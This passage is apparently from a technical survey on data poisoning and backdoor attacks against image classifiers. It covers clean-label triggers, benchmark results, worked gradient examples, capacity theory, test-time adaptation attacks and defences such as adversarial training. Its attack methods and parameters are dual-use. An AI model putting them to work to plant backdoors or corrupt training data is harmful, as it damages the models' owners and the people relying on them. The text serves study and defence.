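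Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, perturbs the image with PGD so that a separately trained network misclassifies it. The perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 300 on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 8 levels would give a norm of 443. With 75 altered images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack's success rate passed 50% for half of the classes, with no apparent drop in clean accuracy. The networks had also learned to classify the poisoned images by the trigger, since the loss on the same images with the trigger removed stayed high throughout training.

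A visible pattern in the corner could reveal the attack. With a fainter pattern, the attack needed about 300 poisoned images. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern at test time, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint one had exceeded 20%. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images made a pattern in one corner useless, but made a pattern repeated in all four corners more effective.

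The attacks of Turner and colleagues need pictures from other classes to compute the perturbations, but someone who uploads their own face to a shared collection, for example, may not know who else is in it. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker has only examples of the target class and unrelated public pictures of the same general kind. Earlier attacks used an arbitrary trigger, which the network had to learn to associate with the class during training. Narcissus computes a trigger that already pushes pictures towards the interior of the class on a surrogate network. This trigger resembles a targeted universal perturbation, except that the attacker also gets the victim to train on it.

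Zeng and colleagues altered 50 of the 100,000 training images (0.05%) in Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes. The trained network gave the attacker's label to 85.81% of test images with the trigger. Earlier clean-label attacks reached at most 1.72% at the same poisoning rate, even with access to the full training set.

### Tests that favoured the attacker

Most early success rates depended on how researchers set up the tests. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced four attacks under roughly their original conditions and then changed one condition at a time. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used the most common training algorithm with random crops and flips, and to 7% when the researchers mirrored the target photograph. The last result matters for physical objects because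 an attacker can rarely predict the exact picture a camera will take.

Some of the original experiments had pre-trained and retrained the network on the same images, which isn't how developers normally adapt a network. Others had used a single pair of classes. Several "clean" poisons were also visibly damaged, including a cat that had become unrecognisable. Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a common benchmark with random targets, a budget of 8/255 and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned:

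| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Turner's backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
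| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The hidden-trigger backdoor is a form of feature collision in which the poisoned images have features similar to those of images with a patch, but do not show the patch.

Only gradient matching remained a serious threat to CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, and its success rate was far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues had measured with twice the budget. The benchmark puts Turner's backdoor at a particular disadvantage because it also applies the limit of 8 levels to the trigger in the training images, whereas the original attack used a fully visible pattern. The poor results therefore show how much that attack depends on a visible trigger, and they don't contradict the original measurements. Results also varied with the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 250 poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against networks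 trained from scratch, and gradient matching 32%.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate of 50% could mean that an attack works half the time on every target, or that it always works on half of the targets and never on the rest. The difference matters to an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images, trying all nine wrong labels for each image and training eight networks for each combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67% of the 900 combinations and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44% of them.

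To predict which targets are hard, Xu and colleagues train networks on clean data and record how steadily they classify the target along the way. They call the measure ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘ,ₙ(xₜ) = yₜ]

Here fₘ,ₙ is the m-th network after n passes through the training data, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 100 networks and 40 passes, a photograph gets 4,000 checks, and one that passes 3,600 of them has an EPA of 0.9. Computing EPA requires no attack. A photograph whose predicted label keeps changing during training probably lies near a decision boundary, where a little poison can change its classification.

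Photographs with a lower EPA were easier to poison. Among three photographs of cars, the one with an EPA of 0.9988 received the attacker's label in 22% of runs, the one with 0.6775 in 90%, and the one with 0.0275 in 99%. Among airplanes, the success rate was 47% for the 50 photographs with the highest EPA and 94% for the 50 with the lowest. The final network's confidence does not show which photographs are easier to poison. In one test, photographs with a lower EPA were twice as easy to poison as those with a higher EPA, although the trained network was almost completely sure of both.

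These groups are extremes, and some low-EPA photographs hardly need poisoning. A clean network misclassifies the car with an EPA of 0.0275 almost every time. In a more detailed analysis, the researchers excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because a clean model already gave the attacker's label. For 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching but −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On Tiny-ImageNet the measure failed, and in one test the steadiest photographs were easier to poison than the least steady. The spread in success rates is well established for CIFAR-10, but EPA predicts it reliably only at the extremes.

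The attack's success also depends on how much of the training set is poisoned. At 1%, nearly all dogs were easy to attack, whatever their EPA. At 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 26% of the steady dogs and 66% of the unsteady ones.

### Pictures that teach a network nothing

Clean-label poison can also spoil learning altogether. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed this as a way for people to protect pictures they post online. Their method reverses the usual attack by looking for a perturbation that makes the loss as small as possible:

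minimise over w: E[ minimise over δ: L(x + δ, y; w) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The program alternates between training a network for a few steps and using PGD to change the pixels in ways that lower the network's loss. Training changes the weights only to the extent that the network's answer is wrong, so if the perturbation alone makes the network answer "dog", the network learns nothing from the dog itself.

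When the pixel values in every CIFAR-10 training image were altered by at most 8 levels, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.8% to 19.9%. Using one shared perturbation for each class lowered it to 16.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Shared random noise also spoiled the training, but a developer could avoid this by stopping before the network came to rely on the noise.

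Huang and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples, made separately for each picture with 20 steps of PGD, did not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues found the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), the number of steps explains the difference, and 250 are enough. Fowl's main attack steers each picture towards a wrong class but keeps the correct label. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) gives an accuracy of 6.25% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned this way, and measured 8.2% with its own copy of the poison.

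Both figures are below chance, which suggests the network had learned something systematic. Suppose the attack perturbs images of dogs towards "cat" but leaves the label "dog". A network that relies on the perturbations learns that faint cat patterns mean "dog", and then calls real cats dogs. In their relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues labelled such images "cat" instead, and their network learned to recognise real animals.

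Developers can undo much of this protection. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training defeats the perturbations of Huang and colleagues, because perturbing the pictures again raises the loss and gives the network something to learn. It proposes perturbations that keep the loss low even under adversarial training. With the method of *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), an adversarially trained network still reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points lower than with clean training data. The paper calls such a model largely unusable, but the model has clearly learned a good deal from the protected pictures, and adversarial training by itself lowers accuracy on clean pictures. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) also reports that its method works less well against the best defences.

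Most of these experiments alter the entire training set, which no single person posting photographs could do. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) mixed protected and clean images. As intended, adding the protected images raised accuracy only slightly above what the clean ones gave alone, but a developer with enough clean images could still train a good model.

### Cloaking faces

Fawkes, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, applies related ideas to face recognition. It alters a person's photographs slightly, so that a recognition system computes features resembling someone else's. A company that collects the altered photographs under the person's real name then stores the wrong features for that name. Its system should then fail to recognize the person in an unaltered picture. People had downloaded the program more than 840,000 times by May 2022.

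The protection weakens if the company also finds unaltered photographs of the same person, and most people who start using such a program already have some online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised a more basic objection. A user has to choose the perturbation before posting a photograph and can't improve it once someone has copied the file. The company can keep the file and wait for a better recognition model, including one trained to ignore the perturbation. A single model that defeats the cloak exposes every photograph the company has saved.

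## How a model learns the wrong association during training

Poisoned pictures change a classifier through the same weight updates that teach it to recognise real objects. In a model with only two weights, a reader can trace by hand how those updates can create a backdoor while the model still labels every clean picture correctly.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each picture. The number c is +1 if the picture shows a dog and −1 if it shows a cat, and t is 1 if the picture contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

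z = w_c·c + w_t·t

The model gives "dog" the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so it answers "dog" when z is above zero. The attacker has poisoned 5% of the training set:

| Images | c | t | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dogs | +1 | 0 | dog |
| 450 clean cats | −1 | 0 | cat |
| 50 cats with the trigger | −1 | 1 | dog |

The label y is 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". With a step size of 1, each training step adds the average of (y − p)·c to w_c and the average of (y − p)·t to w_t.

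Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every picture. The 950 clean images push w_c up and the 50 poisoned ones push it down, which gives w_c = (950 − 50) × 0.5/1,000 = 0.45. Only the poisoned images affect w_t, because t is zero for all the others, so w_t = 50 × 0.5/1,000 = 0.025. A cat with the trigger now scores −0.45 + 0.025 = −0.425, so the model still classifies it as a cat.

As the model gets better at the clean images, they push less. If w_t stayed at zero, w_c would stop rising where the two pulls balance:

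950 / (1 + exp(w_c)) = 50·exp(w_c) / (1 + exp(w_c))

This gives exp(w_c) = 19, or w_c = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. But w_t doesn't stay at zero. The model gets the poisoned cats badly wrong, so they keep raising w_t, by about 0.04 per step for much of the training:

| Steps | w_c | w_t | Score of a cat with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.025 | −0.425 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.37 | −1.62 |
| 20 | 2.48 | 0.79 | −1.69 |
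| 50 | 2.98 | 1.98 | −0.99 |
| 100 | 3.38 | 3.48 | +0.10 |

The growth of w_c slows near 2.94 but continues gradually, because the poisoned images counteract it less as w_t rises. After about 95 steps, w_t overtakes w_c, and the model starts to label cat images that contain the trigger as "dog". It labels every clean image correctly from the first step onward, so an owner who tests it on clean images sees 100% accuracy.

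A stronger trigger works much sooner. If t is 5 instead of 1, the first step gives w_t = 0.125, and the trigger adds 5 × 0.125 = 0.625 to the score. A cat with the trigger then scores −0.45 + 0.625 = 0.175, so the backdoor works after a single step. The strength counts twice, once in the update to w_t and once in the score. For a poisoning rate ρ, the score after the first step is

½·[ρt² − (1 − 2ρ)]

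If 5% of the images are poisoned, this is positive when the trigger strength t is above about 4.2. If 1% are poisoned, t has to be above 9.9. An attacker can therefore make up for a smaller share of poisoned images with a stronger trigger.

The model also learns little from a trigger on correctly labelled pictures. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger, with t = 1, on 50 of the dog pictures. Each of these raises both weights by the same amount, while all the other pictures raise only w_c. The trigger's weight therefore stays below w_c, and the model still labels a cat with the trigger as a cat. Turner and colleagues used objects that were harder to recognise, which corresponds to a smaller c in the poisoned pictures. Gradient matching makes a correctly labelled picture change the weights much as a mislabelled one would.

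### Poisoned images are often learned first

A deep network has to learn to extract c and t from pixels, and the trigger is usually far easier to extract. A patch has the same pixels in the same corner of every poisoned picture, so the updates it causes add up. Dogs differ in pose, colour and background, so many of the updates they cause partly cancel. A patch that looks small to a person may therefore act like a trigger with a large t.

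If a model learns to associate a trigger with a label more easily than it learns to recognize objects, its loss on poisoned images should fall early in training. Li, Koren and colleagues tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a small WideResNet on each poisoned dataset, and recorded the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training set). For six of them, including BadNets and a blended trigger, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

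The network learned the other three attacks more slowly. SIG lays a wave pattern over correctly labelled pictures, while feature collision and LBA, a "latent backdoor" attack, work through the network's internal features. Early in training, the network still learned their poisoned images faster than the clean ones. Li and colleagues found that networks generally learned stronger attacks faster, and learned BadNets images faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 1%.

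*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, found the same pattern in most cases, and learning was faster at higher poisoning rates and intensities. It also found exceptions for BadNets, where the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones. The two-weight model can behave either way. With t = 1, the score of a triggered cat first moves away from the attacker's label, reaching about −1.7 after 16 steps, so the loss on poisoned images rises before it falls. With t = 10, the loss after one step is 0.12 on poisoned images and 0.49 on clean ones.

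Some of the head start may come from the labels. Giving a random 10% of CIFAR-10 images the same label makes that class almost twice as common. A network that had learned only how common each label is would already have a lower loss on the poisoned images, about 1.7 compared with 2.3. This imbalance alone can't bring the loss near zero, and it doesn't arise in attacks that keep the labels correct.

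The averages also hide a large overlap between the losses of individual poisoned and clean images. Li and colleagues took the 1% of training images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training on data poisoned with BadNets. On CIFAR-10, only 26% of these were poisoned, compared with 10% of the whole training set. The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on German traffic signs. By then the network had also learned many easy clean images, so a low loss was weak evidence of poison. Defences that rely on early loss must first widen the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images.

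### Shortcuts and simple rules

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data without depending on the object itself. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them has learned a shortcut and will fail on a cow on a beach. A backdoor is a shortcut that someone planted on purpose. Training adjusts the network only to lower the loss, and associating a patch with the label "dog" lowers the loss on the poisoned pictures as well as any knowledge of dogs could.

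Networks trained by gradient descent also tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. The two-weight model shows one cause. The size of an update depends on how strong and consistent a pattern is, not on whether it is relevant. Once a simple pattern has lowered the loss on a picture, y − p is close to zero for that picture, so the model learns little else from it. This is also why the networks in Turner's experiments had a high loss on poisoned birds when the trigger was removed.

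Li and colleagues explain their loss curves in a similar way. An ordinary collection always contains some difficult pictures that take many epochs to learn, whereas the attacker adds an explicit link between one pattern and one class. They argue that attackers can't easily avoid making this link easy to learn, because a harder trigger needs more poisoned images or works less often. Their results partly support the argument. When they cut the poisoning rate from 10% to 1%, the success rate of SIG fell from 99.5% to 62.1%, while BadNets stayed above 99%. But the success rate of Turner's attack also fell, from 99.8% to 54.4%, even though the model had learned its poisoned images quickly at 10%, so fast learning at one poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that an attack will work at a lower one.

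All these runs left out the random crops and flips that developers usually apply, since these weaken some triggers. The loss curves may therefore fall faster than they would in practice.

### Backdoor learning curves

Loss curves over time don't show which properties of the model or the attack make a backdoor easy to learn. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, varied those properties one by one. They trained classifiers to minimise

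L(D, w) + β·L(P, w) + λ‖w‖²

D is the clean training data and P is the poisoned images. β sets how much the poisoned images count, from 0 (no poison) to 1 (as much as any other image). The last term is regularisation, which penalises large weights, and a larger λ keeps the model simpler. A backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on test images containing the trigger changes with β. Each point is the loss of a fully trained classifier, so the horizontal axis is not training time.

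The steepness of the curve at β = 0 measures how readily a clean model would begin to learn the backdoor. For models whose loss has a single lowest point, it can be calculated without training on any poison:

∂L/∂β = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ · ∇L_P

Here ∇L_P is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training images, and ∇L_test is the gradient of the loss on triggered test images. H contains the second derivatives of the training objective, which describe how strongly the clean data and the penalty hold the weights in place. Raising λ adds to H, so the same poison moves the weights less. The researchers then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1:

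θ = −(2/π)·arctan(∂L/∂β)

If the loss falls at a rate of 3, θ is about 0.80. If it falls at a rate of 0.1, θ is about 0.06, and the model hardly begins to learn the backdoor.

Cinà and colleagues tested logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines on pairs of classes, such as 7 and 1 from MNIST or airplane and frog from CIFAR-10, with 1,500 training images for each pair. The curves were steeper when they poisoned 10% or 20% of the images instead of 1%, when they doubled the width of the patch, and when they weakened the regularisation. Loss on clean images hardly changed in models flexible enough to learn both tasks. In a support vector machine trained on raw digits, the weights grew in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was.

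With some settings, the model had high accuracy on clean images but the backdoor mostly failed. The researchers attribute this to the extra complexity a backdoor requires. A strongly regularised model can learn the large weights needed for the main task but not the additional ones needed for the trigger. One sentence in the paper places these settings at weak regularisation for linear classifiers, which contradicts its other results. Fewer settings produced this combination of high accuracy and a failed backdoor when the trigger was larger or more visible.

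They mapped these settings only for the simpler classifiers. For deep networks, they fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and varied the size of the network and the number of epochs:

| Network and training | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 41.6% | 88.0% | 96% |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 52.6% | 88.9% | 97% |
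| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 72.0% | 94.4% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 80.7% | 95.1% | 99% |

The backdoor worked more often with the larger network and with longer training, especially at the lower poisoning rate. The smallest model came closest to resisting the backdoor while keeping high accuracy on clean images, but the attack still succeeded on two images in five. These success rates are lower than those of many other attacks, perhaps because the model had to learn to label each class as the next one on the list when the trigger was present, which is more to learn than a single false label.

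The slope was of little use for predicting which of these deep networks were vulnerable. Estimating it requires retraining with a small β, and for β = 0.01 all eight values lay between 0.9955 and 0.9992. ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs at the lower poisoning rate had a steeper slope than ResNet-50 trained for 10 epochs at the higher rate, yet its backdoor worked on 52.6% of images, compared with 94.4% for ResNet-50. The finding that simpler models resist backdoors is better supported than the slope's use as a predictor.

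### Spare capacity

In the two-weight model, clean pictures always have t = 0, so w_t can take any value without changing the model's answer on them. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives a general condition for a backdoor to exist, based on this kind of freedom.

They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a true classifier h* that the learner could in principle find. The memorization capacity is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k that the learner can label at will. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, the learner must have some classifier ĥ available such that

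ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for ordinary inputs x

The sets must be irrelevant to the ordinary task, because the classifier has to label ordinary inputs correctly whatever labels it gives the sets. For a backdoor, each set consists of the pictures an attacker can make by adding a permitted trigger to one class, such as the cats with the trigger in the example above. The classifier labels these cats "dog" if w_t is larger than w_c and "cat" if it is smaller. The clean pictures keep their labels in both cases, so the capacity is at least one.

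Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity is at least one and can't if it is zero. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the set of available classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on how many clean examples the learner collects. The poisoned share can therefore be tiny in a large enough collection. Carlini and Terzis similarly observed that the number of poisoned pictures mattered more than their share in CLIP-like models.

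A linear classifier may or may not meet the condition. If the data vary in only s of the d dimensions, its capacity is at least d − s, because the weights in the unused dimensions can take any value. The bottom right corner of an MNIST digit is such an unused dimension, which is why a single bright pixel there made a good trigger for BadNets. With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. If the data instead fill a convex region completely, a linear classifier through the origin has zero capacity, because any change to its boundary would mislabel some ordinary inputs.

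The theorems assume a learner that fits all its training data without error, so capacity shows whether a backdoor is possible, but not how soon it will appear. In the worked example, the model has spare capacity but no working backdoor after 50 training steps. Manoj and Blum also show that limiting the size of a linear learner's weights can prevent it from fitting a sufficiently poisoned training set with the required margin, and this failure is a sign that something is wrong with the data. This agrees with the results on regularisation. Deep networks can memorise even random labels, so they usually have plenty of spare capacity, and its presence does little to distinguish safe networks from vulnerable ones.

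### What later clean training does to a backdoor

Suppose the owner removes every poisoned image and continues to train the two-weight model from w_c = 5 and w_t = 7.5. The remaining images all have t = 0, so they don't change w_t. They do raise w_c, and the trigger would stop working if w_c passed 7.5. But the model already classifies these images correctly, so its updates are tiny, and w_c would need about 1,660 steps to get there at a step size of 1.

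Weight decay speeds up the forgetting. If every step also shrinks both weights by 0.1%, training on clean images keeps w_c at a little over 5, but w_t keeps shrinking and falls below w_c after about 360 steps. A model is therefore more likely to forget a backdoor if something shrinks the unused weights.

Li and colleagues measured how stubborn the association can be in a deep network. They took a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor that worked on every triggered image, and set aside the 20% of training images that looked most suspicious. They then trained on the rest in several ways:

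| Further training | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.4% |
| Fine-tune all layers | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Fine-tune the last layer | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| Train a new network from scratch | 11.2% | 86.0% |

A new network trained on these images learned almost no backdoor, so little poison was left in them. But training on the same images did not remove the backdoor from a network that already had it. When the researchers filtered out only 1% of the images, which left most of the poison in place, even a new network learned the backdoor completely.

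Truong and colleagues, by contrast, had disabled backdoors with a few passes over a small clean dataset. Both results could be right, because the outcome depends on the attack, the step size, the weight decay and which layers change. Retraining only the last layer removed most of the backdoor here, but it also lowered clean accuracy by nearly eight points. An owner who knows that a model was trained on poisoned data can't assume that training it on more clean data will remove the backdoor.

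### Models that keep learning in use

Some classifiers keep updating after release. In online learning, the model trains on new data as they arrive. In test-time adaptation, the model adjusts to the unlabelled pictures it classifies, for instance when fog or a new camera has changed how they look. Altered inputs can gradually change what these models have learned.

In pseudo-labelling, a model labels new pictures itself and then trains on those labels, so this can happen without any labels from the attacker. Suppose the two-weight model starts with w_c = 3 and w_t = 0, and the attacker keeps submitting pictures that contain the trigger and look only faintly like a dog (c = 0.1). The first scores 0.3, so the model labels it "dog" and trains on that label. With a step size of 1, the update raises w_t by 0.43 but w_c by only 0.04. After about 40 such pictures, w_t exceeds w_c, and the model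 labels a clear picture of a cat "dog" whenever it contains the trigger. Ordinary pictures arriving in between would raise w_c and slow the attack down.

Most earlier research on data poisoning assumed a fixed training set. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) began the systematic study of attacks on data streams in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack for someone who can intervene repeatedly. The attacker first uses a series of updates to make the model unusually sensitive to one batch of data, then submits that batch. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, a single update after this preparation cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%, so someone monitoring the model would have had no time to intervene once accuracy dropped sharply.

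#### Attacks through the other pictures in a batch

Test-time adaptation usually handles pictures in batches, so one user's pictures can affect another's results. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each internal number and divide the result by a standard deviation. Both values normally come from the training data, but many adaptation methods recompute them from the current batch.

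Suppose one internal number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the ordinary pictures, and a value of 1 for the victim's picture. The attacker replaces 5% of the batch with pictures for which this number is 10. The average rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4, so the layer now turns the victim's 1 into (1 − 0.5)/2.4, or about 0.2. The later layers receive this lower number even though the victim's picture hasn't changed.

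The attack uses PGD to choose the malicious pictures, recomputing the batch averages at every step and following the gradient of the victim's loss for a chosen wrong label. Wu and colleagues tested it on six adaptation methods, with batches of 200 pictures from versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet that had been degraded by blur, snow and other corruptions:

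| Test pictures | Malicious pictures in the batch | Attack success across the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 26–47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 58–81% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 93–99% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 100% |

The malicious pictures could look like anything. When the researchers limited the changes to 8/255, the attack needed 32 malicious pictures per batch to succeed nearly every time on ImageNet. An attack could also target all the other pictures in the batch. On ImageNet, 20 malicious pictures raised the error rate on the others from 43–48% to 70–79% for the three methods listed. Relying partly on the averages from the original training cut the success rate by about 50 percentage points with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker could compensate by adding more malicious pictures.

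The attacker in these tests knew the model's weights and could see the other users' pictures, which few outsiders can do. The main attack has no lasting effect on the model because it changes averages that the network recomputes for the next batch. However, some adaptation methods also update the weights, and those changes persist.

#### Damage that lasts beyond one batch

Other attacks target the weights that a model carries over from one input to the next. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) made adversarial examples on surrogate models and submitted them to models using four adaptation methods. Those models then performed much worse on other images. The attack didn't need access to the target model's weights, but its effect wore off, and the paper calls the models' eventual recovery inevitable.

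General damage causes mistakes on ordinary pictures, so further training on such pictures tends to repair it. A backdoor can outlast clean training because it causes no mistakes on ordinary pictures, so training on them does little to change it.

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues for more realistic tests, in which the attacker can't see other users' pictures and the damage is measured on those users. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, where many users' devices adapt and share their updates. Attackers with full access to the model did the most damage, but an attack built on a surrogate model also worked. Combining the devices' updates more often strengthened both attacks, because the poisoned updates spread further.

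*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to a backdoor. Earlier targeted attacks pushed a whole class of pictures, along with similar pictures that were not targets, towards a wrong label, so the operator could notice that one label had become unusually common. The new attack is designed to change the label only for pictures that carry the attacker's trigger and to keep the overall mix of labels close to normal. Nguyen and Nguyen report high success rates on the degraded versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for attacks that used only inputs to a model already in use.

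## Defences against perturbed images, and how they are tested

The owner of a classifier can train it on perturbed pictures, try to remove the perturbation from each picture before classifying it, or use a detector to reject suspicious pictures. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) places most published defences in one of these groups and counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later tests showed to be ineffective. A defence can therefore score well because the test was weak.

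### Training on perturbed pictures

In adversarial training, the network learns from perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this in 2017 as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over w: E[ maximise over δ: L(x + δ, y; w) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner problem is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation, and the outer one is the choice of weights. For each batch of training pictures, the program takes these steps:

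1. Run PGD on every picture against the current weights, usually for 7 to 10 steps.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed, backpropagate to the weights and update them.
4. Discard the perturbed pictures, because the new weights call for new perturbations.

The third step holds δ fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this still gives the correct gradient for the outer problem when δ is the exact worst perturbation. PGD finds only an approximate worst perturbation, so the update is approximate too.

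A logistic regression with two inputs shows how training on perturbed pictures changes what a model learns. Suppose a picture of a dog has a value of 1 for the visible shape and 0.02 for a faint texture, and the weights are 1 and 10. The dog score is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 lowers them to 0.97 and −0.01, and the score falls to 0.87. Each training update adds (1 − p) times the input to the weights, where p is the probability of "dog". On the original picture, a step of size 1 raises the shape's weight by 0.23 and the texture's by 0.005. On the perturbed picture, it raises the shape's weight by 0.29 but lowers the texture's by 0.003. The model therefore gradually stops relying on the texture, which is what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature.

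### Cost and overfitting

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten of them takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Developers can avoid most of this by using a single gradient step from a random starting point. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares the two approaches for attacks that change only a few pixels. Multi-step training took 4 hours 27 minutes, and the resulting model classified 41.6% of test images correctly under the strongest attack. A one-step method that also smooths the loss took 1 hour 5 minutes and reached 52.2%. The smoothing probably matters more here than the number of steps, because multi-step training with additional techniques reached 52.8% in just under five hours.

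One-step training can also lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step perturbations it sees during training but has no defence against stronger attacks. In CIFAR-100 tests from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one-step training gave 22.68% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to the 23.78% from ten-step training. At 32/255, one-step training gave 0.00%, ten-step training gave 4.13%, and a one-step method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting gave 3.46%.

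Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly, called robust overfitting. Developers usually cut the learning rate, the step size of the weight updates, at set points during training. According to Robey, robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut and then falls significantly as training continues. The network is learning to resist perturbations of its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that stopping at the peak gave as much robustness as almost all the newer training methods of the time.

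### The TRADES objective

Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it uses only perturbed pictures, so nothing in the objective directly rewards accuracy on clean ones. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups: pictures the classifier already gets wrong, and pictures it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

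minimise over w: E[ L(x, y; w) + β · maximise over δ: KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities move when the attacker perturbs the picture:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for cat, dog and frog, and the perturbation changes them to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.31. With β = 6, a common choice, the second term is 1.85, compared with 0.40 for the clean loss, so it makes up most of the total loss. The second term penalises any difference between the predictions before and after the perturbation, without using the true label. The developer chooses β to set how much clean accuracy to give up for more stable predictions.

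The RobustBench ranking lists TRADES at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Mądry's method at 87.14% and 44.04% on a network of the same architecture. TRADES's new objective cannot account for the whole nine-point gain in robust accuracy, because Rice and colleagues reached 85.34% and 53.42% without it, using early stopping on a wider network.

### Masked gradients

PGD fails to find adversarial examples when the gradient is misleading, even if there are many of them. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, failed as a defence for this reason. They trained a first network with a softmax that divides every score by a temperature T, then trained a second network at the same temperature on the first one's probabilities. They set the second network's temperature back to 1 for use. This defence cut the success rate of the attacks of the time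 from 95% to 0.5%.

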